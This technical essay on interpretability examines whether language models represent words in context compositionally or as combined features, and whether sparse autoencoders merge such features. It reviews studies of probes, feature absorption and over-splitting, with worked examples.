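Wattenberg and Viégas conjecture that multiplication might explain some of the latents Bricken and colleagues found. Bricken and colleagues report one latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. If the model multiplies $m$ features by one another, an autoencoder has up to $m^2$ combinations to find, and it will probably miss the rare ones. Wattenberg and Viégas hope that a method for factoring such latents would recover the simpler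 features. The same latents could also come from a local code or from the autoencoder itself.

OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, provides a test case. Linear probes on its activations can classify each of the 64 squares as empty, holding the current player's piece or holding the opponent's. This gives 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that computes all 192 directions from a vector for each square, a vector for each state and a shared map. It matched the 99% accuracy of probes that learn each direction separately, with 58% of their parameters.

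Most of that saving arises because a square's three scores are compared to choose one answer, so only the differences between them matter, and two numbers can describe those. This has little to do with shared structure, and the probe still used 52 dimensions for the 64 squares. The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence of shared structure, because it follows the rows and columns of the board even though the probe was never given the layout.

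Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tried the same idea on sentences like "the actor will see the chef". They fitted tensor products of words and grammatical positions to the activations of six models, then used the fitted vectors to construct sparse autoencoders with one latent for each pair, such as "actor" as subject. These autoencoders accounted for 96% of the variation in the activations on average, compared with 98% for ordinary trained ones. An autoencoder with a latent for each pair can therefore describe a model's activations well even if the model builds the pairs from shared parts.

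### Reading the codes and meeting new combinations

If a later layer has the context vector $v$, it can recover the word from a tensor product with a linear step, because multiplying the table $u v^{\top}$ by $v$ gives $u$ times the squared length of $v$. It can also recover the word without $v$, as long as no context vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Otherwise a linear step may fail to identify the word. Suppose plain text multiplies the word vector by 1 and parentheses multiply it by −1. Then "the" is (1, 0) in plain text and (−1, 0) in parentheses, while "of" is (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each word's two vectors average to zero, so no weighted sum can tell the words apart, but the square of the first number is 1 for "the" and 0 for "of". Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, included a probe that multiplies activation values together for this reason. A failed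 linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

| Code | Directions | What a linear step can read | Combinations not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | $m + n$ | any word, any context and any single pair, but not every set of pairs | covered by the known parts |
| Local | $m \times n$ | any word, context or set of pairs | need new directions |
| Multiplicative | up to $m \times n$, built from $m + n$ vectors | the same as the local code if the word vectors are independent and the context vectors are too; otherwise less | have a direction, but later layers may not know how to use it |

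The table assumes that the directions are independent. Superposition makes all of these readings less exact.

The last column matters because a model has to process many combinations that were not in its training data. In a compositional code, whatever the next layer has learned about "the" and about knitting patterns applies immediately to "the" in a knitting pattern. In a local code, that combination needs a new direction, and the next layer has no trained weights for it. Multiplication provides a direction, but the next layer can use what it has learned only if that direction overlaps with those of familiar combinations. If the word and context vectors are all at right angles, there is no overlap, and the next layer is no better prepared than with a local code. Zhang and McCoy report that their fitted tensor products did extend to word-and-position pairs left out of the fitting.

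There is also a theoretical argument for sums. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that under standard training, a model that reliably handles unseen combinations of concepts must represent each combination as a sum of parts, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. They found this structure only partially in three families of image models, and models with more of it did better on new combinations.

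Zhang and McCoy similarly argue that a separate concept for every word in every grammatical position would require far too many concepts, yet language models handle language well. This is a good argument against a local code for everything, but a weaker one against a local code for "the" in physics text, which occurs constantly. A model could have separate directions for a few thousand common combinations and represent the rest as sums.

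### Interactions that words share

The rank of the interaction is the number of independent directions its vectors span. With $m$ words and $n$ contexts, it is at most $(m-1)(n-1)$, because the interaction terms for each word, and for each context, add up to zero. For Houghton and colleagues' 60 forms and four classes, the maximum is 59 × 3 = 177. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) has a smaller example, with three variables that each take two values. The six vectors differ from their average in at most five dimensions: two for the variables, one for the values and two for the interaction.

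A real interaction could have a much lower rank than the maximum. Suppose the model has one extra direction for "a noun phrase is coming inside parentheses", and uses it after "the", "a" and "this" but not after "of". The interaction then has the form

$$w(t,c) = p(t)\,q(c)\,d,$$

apart from the adjustment for averages. Here $d$ is the extra direction, $p(t)$ is large for words that introduce noun phrases, and $q(c)$ is large in parentheses. This is multiplication again, but on top of a sum. The model isn't purely compositional, because $w$ is not zero. It doesn't have a separate feature for "the in parentheses" either, because "a" and "this" use the same direction. With a thousand words, a thousand contexts and 20 shared directions of this kind, the model needs 2,020 directions instead of a million.

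A low rank doesn't establish sharing, because the rank can't exceed the number of dimensions in the activation. Even a local code for a million combinations, stored in superposition in a layer of 512 neurons, would have an interaction of rank 512 at most. It's better to check whether the interaction for one word predicts the interaction for similar words in the same context.

### "Composite" features

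Two opposite meanings of "composite" make the literature harder to follow. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) calls a vector a composite latent when it is the sum of the vectors for several active concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "composite features" for single latents that merge several factors, such as one for "red triangle" that replaces latents for "red" and "triangle". "Composed feature" has the same ambiguity. A composed feature for "the in physics" could be the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for physics, or one separate direction for the combination.

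### A statistical test of reducibility

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, offer a formal definition of when a feature with several dimensions breaks down into smaller ones. They rotate and shift its coordinates, then divide them into two groups, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The feature is reducible if some rotation satisfies either of these conditions:

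- The two groups are statistically independent, so that $p(y_1, y_2) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2)$. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
- The two groups are never active together. Their example is the breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed.

They designed this definition to find features that need several dimensions, such as the circle on which GPT-2 arranges the days of the week. It is much less helpful for choosing between the codes for words in context, because both can be reducible. A pure sum is reducible if word and context occur independently, and a pure local code is reducible because its combinations, like the breeds of dog, are never active together.

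Words and contexts are also rarely independent. Suppose that "the" and "of" are equally common overall, as are plain text and parentheses, but "the" makes up 80% of the cases in parentheses and 20% of those in plain text. Suppose also that the model uses a pure sum, so the four activations form a perfect square. The coordinates for word and context then share about 0.28 bits of information, and no other rotation reduces this. The independence condition therefore fails because of how words are distributed in the text, even though the model only adds word and context.

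The four corners meet the other condition if we rotate the square by 45 degrees. One coordinate is then active only for "the" in parentheses and "of" in plain text, and the other only for the remaining two combinations. The representation is therefore reducible under the test, but neither of the two parts corresponds to the word or the context.

This weakness matters most for combinations like "<" in HTML, where the word depends heavily on the context. The interaction term avoids the weakness by weighting every combination equally, however often it occurs. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are statistical and involve no intervention on the model.

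### What "a single feature" could mean

People who ask whether "the in physics" is a single feature could be asking any of three questions.

A linear probe that picks out "the" in physics texts would show that the combination can be detected. But such a probe could work with either a pure sum or a local code, so its success wouldn't show which one the model uses.

A stricter question is whether the combination has its own direction. It does in a local code but not in a pure sum. With shared interactions it is a matter of degree, since the interaction term for "the in physics" might be mostly the same as the one for "a in physics". Researchers can investigate this by estimating $w$ from real activations.

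The remaining question is whether the model uses the combination as a unit, so that later computation depends on the pair and not just on its parts. Even if the model has a direction for the pair, later layers might not use it. The model can also use the pair without such a direction, because a neuron with a suitable threshold can respond to the pair when the layer below contains only the sum of the word and context features.

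Dawlah and colleagues found a related gap between what probes can detect and what models use when they studied how three language models represent who did what to whom. Linear probes identified each person's role almost perfectly from the full residual stream. The probes did worse on a small part of the stream that researchers can translate into words than on a random part of the same size. Yet pushing the activation along a role direction in that small part changed the answers two of the models gave about who had acted. These pushes had no more effect on how the models assigned people to roles than control pushes of equal strength.

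## The argument that sharp predictions need combined features

Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations for the many latents for "the". The autoencoder's L1 penalty might merge features that the model stores separately, because a local code is sparser than a compositional one. Alternatively, the model itself might have features for combinations of a token and its context. They thought the model probably does have such features, at least to some extent, because combined features could make its predictions sharper.

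Their reasoning takes only a few sentences. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. In a one-layer model, each feature in the MLP layer raises or lowers every token's logit by an amount proportional to the feature's strength.
2. If the model represents "the" and physics separately, its logits at "the" in a physics text are a sum. "The" raises the tokens that usually follow "the", and physics raises the tokens that are common in physics.
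3. The best prediction is sometimes sharper than this sum, which means that it puts more probability on a few tokens, such as "Lagrangian".
4. Only a local code can produce the sharper prediction, so the model gains from having a feature for "the in physics".

The claims about addition follow from the model's architecture, apart from the rescaling step. The text determines whether the best prediction is sharper than the sum, and Bricken and colleagues say only that the model "might wish" for sharper predictions. The claim that only a local code will work is too strong.

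### "Lagrangian" after "the"

The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, or the log-odds. As an invented example, suppose that the log-odds of "Lagrangian" (a quantity physicists use to derive equations of motion) against some reference word are −12 after an ordinary word in ordinary text. The current word "the" adds 4, and a physics context adds 5. With separate features, the log-odds at "the" in a physics text are therefore −12 + 4 + 5 = −3. The odds are then about 0.05, or one "Lagrangian" for every 20 appearances of the reference word.

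Now suppose that the true log-odds are −1, or odds of 0.37. The sum is too low by 2, so the model underestimates the odds by a factor of about 7. Increasing the separate contributions to 5 for "the" and 6 for physics would correct the total for "the" in physics, but the model would then overestimate the odds of "Lagrangian" by a factor of 2.7 both after "the" in a recipe and after other words in a physics text. Adding the missing 2 without these errors requires a separate term that is present only when the word and the context are both present. This is an interaction term like the one defined in the previous section, but in log-odds instead of activations.

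We can also estimate how much correcting this error would lower the model's loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If "Lagrangian" and the reference word were the only candidates, the missing 2 would raise the average loss at these positions by about 0.27. If "the" in physics made up one token in 10,000, correcting the error would lower the overall loss by only about 0.00003. Extra terms therefore reduce the loss most for very common words. The many latents for "the", "of" and the full stop fit both this explanation and the alternative, because an autoencoder also benefits most from devoting latents to common words.

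### How sharp a sum can be

Adding logits multiplies odds. In the example, "the" multiplies the odds of "Lagrangian" by 55 and physics multiplies them by 148, so together they multiply the odds by about 8,100. A combined feature is useful only when the odds differ from this product, as they do here by a further factor of 7.

Bayes' rule shows when to expect a departure. Let $t$ be the current word, $c$ the context, $y$ a possible next word and $r$ the reference word. Then

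$$\log\frac{P(y \mid t,c)}{P(r \mid t,c)} = \log\frac{P(y)}{P(r)} + \log\frac{P(t,c \mid y)}{P(t,c \mid r)}.$$

Suppose the current word and the context are statistically independent among the places where $y$ comes next, and also among the places where $r$ comes next. The last term then splits into one part for the word and one for the context, and the sum is exact.

By this standard, "Lagrangian" may be a poor example. It is a technical noun wherever it appears, so "the" probably comes before it about as often in physics as in other subjects. If so, predicting it requires little or no extra term. "Gauge" may be a better example because outside physics it is often a verb, as in "to gauge interest", so "the" probably comes before a smaller share of its uses there. A sum would then underestimate the probability of "gauge" after "the" in physics. Whether a combination needs an extra term therefore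 depends on the next word, and researchers could measure this from text without looking inside a model.

Language models make some specific predictions by adding together less specific contributions. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They measured how much each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, adds directly to each token's logit. Some heads attend to the subject and raise tokens connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the words "country of" and raise many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". Both groups raise "Italy", so it gets the highest total, even though most of the contributions could not single it out alone.

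The heads' contributions were largely separate. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head that extracts facts about the subject still raised the score for "basketball", even though the prompt calls for a country. The heads that raise the scores for many countries did so by about the same amount regardless of the subject, although preliminary results suggested that this is less true in larger models.

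This closely parallels "the" in physics, with the requested type of answer in place of "the" and the subject in place of physics. But Chughtai and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, so their results show that a sum can be enough but not how often it is. The separation was also incomplete, because some heads attended to both parts of the prompt and information about the subject had already moved into the words "country of".

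### Predictions of narrower latents

Bricken and colleagues also found that narrower latents predict more specific words. The table shows a broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose and three narrower latents from a wider dictionary.

| Kind of text | Dictionary width | Some of the next words it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical prose in general | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| Machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
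| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

These predictions are good evidence that the model distinguishes field theory from algebra and uses the distinction, but weaker evidence that it has a combined feature for "the" in each subject. Separate features for "the" and the subject would predict the same words if their effects were added. The feature for "the" raises the scores of nouns, and the feature for field theory raises the scores of "gauge", "Lagrangian", "spacetime" and other words common in the subject, so field theory nouns get the highest totals.

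The same holds if the autoencoder has merged two features. Suppose a latent's decoder direction is $d = \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2$, where $d_1$ is the model's direction for "the" and $d_2$ its direction for field theory. Because the MLP layer's effect on the logits is linear, the latent's effect on every logit is $\alpha$ times the effect of $d_1$ plus $\beta$ times the effect of $d_2$. The words whose logits it raises most would look just as specific as those of a true combined feature.

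To tell the accounts apart, a researcher would also have to vary the current word. They could measure how much switching the context from ordinary text to field theory raises the score of "gauge" relative to a reference word when the current word is "the", then repeat the measurement with "of" or "some". Equal increases would fit a sum, while a larger increase after "the" would suggest an extra term. A list of the words that one latent promotes can't provide this comparison.

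### Extra terms that several words share

Even where the model needs an extra term, the missing 2 could come from a shared interaction like those in the previous section, such as one direction for upcoming noun phrases in physics texts. The model therefore doesn't need a separate feature for "the in physics". The sharper-predictions argument shows that a pure sum is sometimes not good enough, but it doesn't show that the model uses a local code.

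In the example, the log-odds rise by 11, from −12 to −1. The word and the context separately contribute 9 of that, and the extra term contributes the other 2. A model could therefore get most of its prediction from separate features and add a small correction for the pair. An autoencoder with a single latent for "the in physics" would not show this division.

### How a neuron computes a combination

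The missing 2 in the logit could come from a single neuron like the one in the previous section, which subtracts 1.5 from the sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU. Suppose it receives an input of 1 from "the" and an input of 1 from physics, and its output weight for "Lagrangian" is 4. When both are present, it outputs 0.5, which raises the logit for "Lagrangian" by 2.

| Current word and text | Log-odds from the sum | Before the ReLU | Output | Final log-odds |
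|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word, ordinary text | −12 | −1.5 | 0 | −12 |
| "The", ordinary text | −8 | −0.5 | 0 | −8 |
| Another word, physics | −7 | −0.5 | 0 | −7 |
| "The", physics | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The neuron changes only the prediction that was wrong, and its threshold filters out weak interference.

A neuron can just as easily respond to a group of words. If "the", "a" and "this" each provide an input of 1, the neuron responds to any of them in a physics text. Only one of them can be the current word, so their inputs never add up to activate the neuron in ordinary text.

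One reason to look for such combinations in the MLP layer is that it can respond to several pieces of information at once. Another is that a one-layer model doesn't need its MLP layer to add separate contributions from word and context. The residual stream carries both the current word's starting vector and the attention layer's output to the logits, bypassing the neurons. The neurons are therefore free to handle whatever that sum misses.

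But the MLP layer also does work that the rest of the model could do. One of its latents helps predict the "19" in "COVID-19", though attention could in principle do this alone. Similarly, a latent for "the in physics" in the MLP layer could reflect contributions that the model could have made without that layer.

### How context reaches a neuron

The neuron in the example needs an input that measures how much the text resembles physics. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) worked out how the first layer of GPT-2 Small provides such inputs. An attention head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens, after dividing the weights by their total so that they add up to 1. A token's contribution therefore depends on which other tokens are present.

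In six of the first-layer heads, the total is fairly stable. These heads spread their attention weights over a long stretch of text, and the weights depend only weakly on which tokens it contains. Treating the total as constant simplifies the calculation, because each token then pushes a neuron up or down by an amount that depends on the token and how far back it is, and these amounts add up. Gibson estimated the totals from one sample text and calculated the pushes from the model's weights. He found hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding text, including some that were inactive on the sample.

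Neuron 508, for example, gets its largest contributions from words such as "universe", "telescope" and "Jupiter". Neuron 704 separates British from American spelling, with "favour" and "centre" increasing its input and "color" and "center" decreasing it. On 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' real contribution to these neurons, and left about 14% of the variation unexplained. It did worse on texts with an unusual proportion of common words, and consistently underestimated how much text from the Bible contributed to a neuron for religious text.

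The approximation provides half of the mechanism, a simple sum that gives a neuron information about the text's topic. Gibson fixed the current token at "the" in these measurements, so they don't show whether neuron 508 responds more to "the" than to "orbit" in an astronomy text. A neuron that receives this sum could represent astronomy alone or astronomy combined with the current word.

### Models with more than one layer

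The sharper-predictions argument is weaker for the early layers of a deep model, because they can keep "the" and physics separate and a later MLP layer can compute the combination when a prediction requires it. It is strongest just before the output, because the logits depend linearly on the final residual-stream vector, apart from the rescaling. If a model's predicted log-odds contain an extra 2 for "the" in physics, the final vector must contain an interaction term that accounts for whatever part of the 2 the rescaling doesn't produce.

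Neurons of the kind expected from this argument do occur in late layers. Elhage and colleagues compare the ones they found, such as a neuron that helps produce "stragglers", to extra items in the output vocabulary that are available only when the preceding tokens meet certain conditions. But their neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans are in early layers, where the argument is weak.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a finding by Voita and colleagues that some neurons in the OPT family of models appear dedicated to a few specific token sequences, and that larger models have more of them. Such neurons therefore don't seem to be just a workaround in small models. They depend on neighbouring tokens, though, and models may handle a broader context, such as the subject of physics, differently.

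*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) found both addition and combination in the small model Pythia 70M, which has a neuron that is active on German text. Fixing this neuron at its average value for English text raised the model's loss on German by more than 10%. Part of the effect was simple addition, because the neuron directly raises the logits of common German tokens and leaves those of common English tokens almost unchanged. The rest passed through later layers, where some neurons recognise and continue common German sequences only if the German neuron is active. The model therefore represents German separately and combines it with particular tokens afterwards.

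The order of events during training fits poorly with the claim that models combine features to sharpen their predictions. The model learned to detect German and to predict 189 selected three-token German sequences at about the same time, early in training. At first, holding the German neuron constant barely affected those predictions. This effect grew slowly until holding the neuron constant more than doubled the loss on the sequences, but the model had become only marginally better at predicting them.

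Quirke and colleagues suspect that the combination reduces interference. Unrelated text can partly activate a detector for a rare sequence, and requiring the German neuron to be active as well would prevent this in text that isn't German. Combined features might therefore be useful even where a sum already predicts the next word well. Quirke and colleagues chose sequences whose predictions depended on the German neuron, so the results don't show how many of the model's predictions work this way.

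## The argument that sparse autoencoders create the combinations

The other explanation Bricken and colleagues considered is that the model stores word and context separately and the autoencoder merges them. They wrote that, in this case, a better method might recover the separate features from the same model. A small construction shows that an autoencoder can produce a perfect token-in-context latent even when the model only adds the word and context features together.

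### A perfect latent from a pure sum

Let $u$ be the model's direction for "the" and $v$ its direction for physics, both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore all other features, the activation is $u + v$ at "the" in a physics text, $u$ at "the" elsewhere, and $v$ at other words in a physics text. This is a purely compositional code, so the interaction term is zero.

A dictionary with one latent for each direction rebuilds $u + v$ exactly. Both latents have the value 1, so together they add 2 to the sum that the L1 penalty charges for. Now add a third latent with this encoder and decoder direction:

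$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(u+v)\cdot x - \sqrt{2}\big), \qquad d = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

At "the" in a physics text, $(u+v)\cdot x$ is 2, so $z$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and the latent contributes $\sqrt{2}\,d = u + v$. This one latent reconstructs the activation exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 1.41 instead of 2. When only the word or only the context is present, $(u+v)\cdot x$ is 1 and the latent stays at zero.

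The two original latents now have to switch off when "the" and physics occur together, or the reconstruction would include both parts twice. Encoder weights of $u - v$ for "the" and $v - u$ for physics switch them off in this case.

| Text | "The in physics" | "The" | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" in a physics text | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| "The" elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another word in a physics text | 0 | 0 | 1 |
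| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined latent switches off when "the" moves to a different text and when a different word replaces it, so it meets the definition of a token-in-context latent. When only one part is present, the latent is exactly at its threshold, which would make it sensitive to noise. A steeper encoder solves this. With weights of $2(u+v)$ and an offset of −2.59, the latent still returns 1.41 for the pair, but when only one part is present, the input to the ReLU is −0.59.

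A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty but a similar incentive, because the combined latent uses one of the $k$ places instead of two. *Sparse but Wrong* proves that when an autoencoder has too few active latents, mixing features lowers the reconstruction error, even without a sparsity penalty. The proof uses two features at right angles and two latents, of which only one can be active. Suppose one latent matches the second feature. If the features occur together a tenth as often as the first occurs alone, the error is lowest when the other latent tilts about 6 degrees from the first feature towards the second. If they occur together as often as the first occurs alone, the best tilt is about 32 degrees. The theorem doesn't apply when the autoencoder has enough active latents for every feature present, but nobody knows how many that is for a language model.

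### Which pairs an autoencoder would merge

With 1,000 words and 50 contexts, a dictionary needs 1,050 latents to represent each word and context separately, or 50,000 to represent every word-context pair. A narrow dictionary therefore can't have a latent for every pair, and we can estimate which pairs it would merge first.

This example uses $\lambda = 0.1$ in the loss defined earlier and assumes that every feature has length 1. A latent for a feature that the dictionary lacks lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time the feature occurs, because it removes most of a reconstruction error of 1. A combined latent for a pair whose parts the dictionary already covers lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs. Adding the combined latent next therefore lowers the average loss more only if the pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as the missing feature.

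If "the" makes up 5% of tokens in every subject and physics makes up 2% of the text, "the" in physics occurs once in 1,000 tokens. A latent for it is worth more than a latent for any missing feature rarer than one in 16,000 tokens. The same calculation implies that the most common words get such latents first, which fits the many latents for "the", "a", "of" and the full stop. It also explains why token-in-context latents multiply as dictionaries get wider. However, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has very specific features, which a narrow dictionary only summarizes, and this would produce the same order.

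The construction assumes that word and context always have the same relative strength. If a text is only loosely about physics, the activation at "the" might be $u + 0.5v$. The combined latent always adds equal amounts of $u$ and $v$, so its best reconstruction leaves a squared error of 0.125 unless another latent corrects it. Merging should therefore work best for contexts that are either present or absent, such as parentheses, and less well for subjects that are a matter of degree.

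Peng and colleagues prove that if a model's features form a suitable sparse dictionary, no other dictionary of this kind can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents. This would rule out the construction if the theorem's assumptions held. The theorem assumes that the features' strengths vary freely, but in the construction they are fixed. It also assumes that every set of features, up to the maximum number active at once, occurs together, which is false for real text because "the" and "of" never occur at the same position.

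Their argument against coining "sidewalktree" is also weaker for wide dictionaries, because an autoencoder with spare latents can use one latent for the tree, one for the sidewalk and one for both together, as in the table above.

### A toy model with known features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether merging happens in practice. They used artificial data so that they would know the true features. They suggested that "the" in mathematical text might be a composition of the same kind.

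Their data had two sets of two features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Each example contained one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two numbers. It stored the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained autoencoders on these two numbers, with five learning rates and five strengths of the L1 penalty.

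The autoencoders mostly learned the four diagonal directions, one for each pair of colour and shape. The table compares the results with the average L1 penalty of each solution, assuming perfect reconstruction and feature strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Data | Cost of separate latents | Cost of combined latents | What the autoencoders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape equally strong | 1.00 | 0.71 | mostly combined latents |
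| Strengths independent | 1.00 | 0.94 | almost always combined latents |
| Strengths independent, 75% of examples with only one feature | 0.63 | 0.77 | sometimes separate, sometimes combined |

In the first two conditions, the combined latents incur a lower L1 penalty, as in the $\sqrt{2}$ construction. In the third they incur a higher one, so the penalty can't explain why some autoencoders still learned them. A more likely reason is that training got stuck in a poor solution, which both Anders and a commenter on the post suspected was happening elsewhere in the experiment. The post's claim that autoencoders find combined latents even when the true features occur alone 75% of the time is correct, but it isn't good evidence about the penalty.

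Another commenter objected that the training data contain no information about which directions were the original ones. Any sum of a colour and a shape is equally a sum along the two diagonals, so finding the diagonals could count as a success. A third commenter argued that the data actually favour the diagonals, because the diagonals let the autoencoder use smaller activations. Anders accepted this for the first condition, writing that the true features in that data were not the ones he had intended. He also said he hadn't realised the diagonals were natural directions for the second data set.

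The objection is convincing for the first condition, where every activation lies on a diagonal. It is less convincing for the second, where the activations fill a square with sides parallel to the original axes, because a method that looks for independent quantities could recover those axes. It fails for the third, where most activations lie on the original axes. The third condition also most resembles language, in which "the" and physics often occur without each other.

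Anders also argued that the choice of directions matters more in language models than in the toy example. In the toy example, adding half of one diagonal to half of another recovers "red". But he didn't know how to recover a language model's general feature for "the", if it has one, from separate latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C.

The experiment is a special case because it has four features and just as many pairs. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 features and 100 pairs, and each pair would be much rarer than its colour or shape. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the true features when pairs are rare enough. A commenter pointed to earlier work by Sharkey and colleagues, who used a larger toy model and found settings that recovered its features. Anders replied that most of the measurements in that work were averages over all features, which could hide a few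 strongly correlated features that had merged.

Till proposed discouraging merging by penalizing similar decoder directions. Anders and colleagues tested two versions of this penalty, and neither helped. The four diagonals are as far apart as the four original directions, so the penalty does not favor either set.

### Feature absorption in language models

The best evidence that autoencoders merge features in real language models comes from feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first produced it in a toy model with four features at right angles to each other. One feature was active in a quarter of the examples and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rare features active only when the common one was. The common feature's latent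 switched off whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions.

This is the $\sqrt{2}$ construction applied to a feature that occurs only alongside another. It needs no extra latent, because one latent covers the more common feature alone and the other covers the two together. Merging "the" with physics takes an extra latent, since each also occurs without the other.

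Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a property with clear answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and recorded its residual-stream activations at the word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, then searched the model's public autoencoders, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, for the latent that best matched the probe. None of the best-matching latents identified first letters as reliably as the probes.

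In layer 3, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's similarity. But the "short" latent's activation on "short" was about five times the "starts with S" latent's typical activation, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

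Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the general property on the token "short", even though the latent labelled with that property was off.

This is stronger evidence than a successful probe usually provides. As Olah pointed out, a probe can find "red" in a local code by adding up the directions for all red shapes. But Chanin and colleagues tested their probes only on words held out of training, and a sum of separate directions for the training words wouldn't work on new ones. The words that start with S must therefore share a direction, at least in part.

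The researchers also measured how common absorption is. They counted a word as a case of absorption if it met three conditions:

- The probe identified its first letter correctly, but every latent assigned to that letter was inactive.
- One other latent had a far larger effect on the model's answer than any other.
- That latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

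Chanin and colleagues calculated the absorption rate by dividing the number of such words by the number that the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in dictionaries with fewer active latents. Absorption also occurred in autoencoders, including TopK ones, for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They think the rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several latents share the general property or where the main latent is only weakly active. They could not apply the measure beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to another position.

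"The in physics" is a special case of "the", just as "short" is a special case of words that start with S. If a dictionary has a latent for "the in physics", we should expect its general latent for "the" to be inactive in physics text. This inactivity is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a general feature for "the". But it is useful for a model to represent "short" as a word with its own meaning, so we can't conclude from this example that an autoencoder would create a combination that has no distinct meaning.

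Follow-up work supports the view that absorption depends on which features occur together in the training data. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a training method that disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the text and reduced absorption in autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Because the method changes the autoencoder's training but not the language model, at least some of the absorption must come from that training. Other researchers have changed the autoencoder's design, as in Matryoshka autoencoders, or applied a second autoencoder to the decoder directions of the first.

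Autoencoders can also make the opposite mistake and use one shared direction for several specific features. *HiPACE* (2026) derives the penalty at which this becomes the cheaper option:

$$\lambda_c = \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of specific features active at once, not the setting of a TopK autoencoder, and $\alpha$ is the size of the part unique to each feature. With two active features and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. With only one active feature, there is no finite threshold, because replacing one latent with another doesn't reduce the number of active latents. So if each "the" occurs in only one subject, the L1 penalty doesn't favor a general latent for "the" over specific ones. A shortage of latents could still lead the autoencoder to use a general one.

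### Splits that repeat but mean nothing

An autoencoder can also divide a single property into many latents. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs once. Three properties describe each sentence: the name that occurs once, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

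The researchers built a dictionary by hand, computing one vector for each value of each property from average activations. Adding three of these vectors to the overall average approximated the activations well enough for the model to do the task. Changing one vector usually changed the intended property and left the others alone. Although a sum of separate parts describes these activations well, the researchers note that an autoencoder could in principle have one latent for every combination of the three values. It would need about 100,000 latents, far more than any autoencoder they trained had, but only one would be active per sentence.

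Makelov and colleagues found that, in one attention head, their autoencoders split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences that shared the same order. The groups overlapped little, and none had a clear meaning. The researchers call this over-splitting and reproduced it in a toy model whose activations form two round clouds of points. An autoencoder with many suitably random latents had a lower loss than one with a single latent per cloud, for any strength of the L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. They add that over-splitting doesn't necessarily mean the autoencoder has failed, since the order of the names may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's states.

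Over-splitting shows that an autoencoder can divide a property where the model has no meaningful division, although it is a different process from merging a word with its context. Latents for "the" in text on recognisable subjects are more meaningful than the groups that over-splitting produces, because they at least track something in the text.

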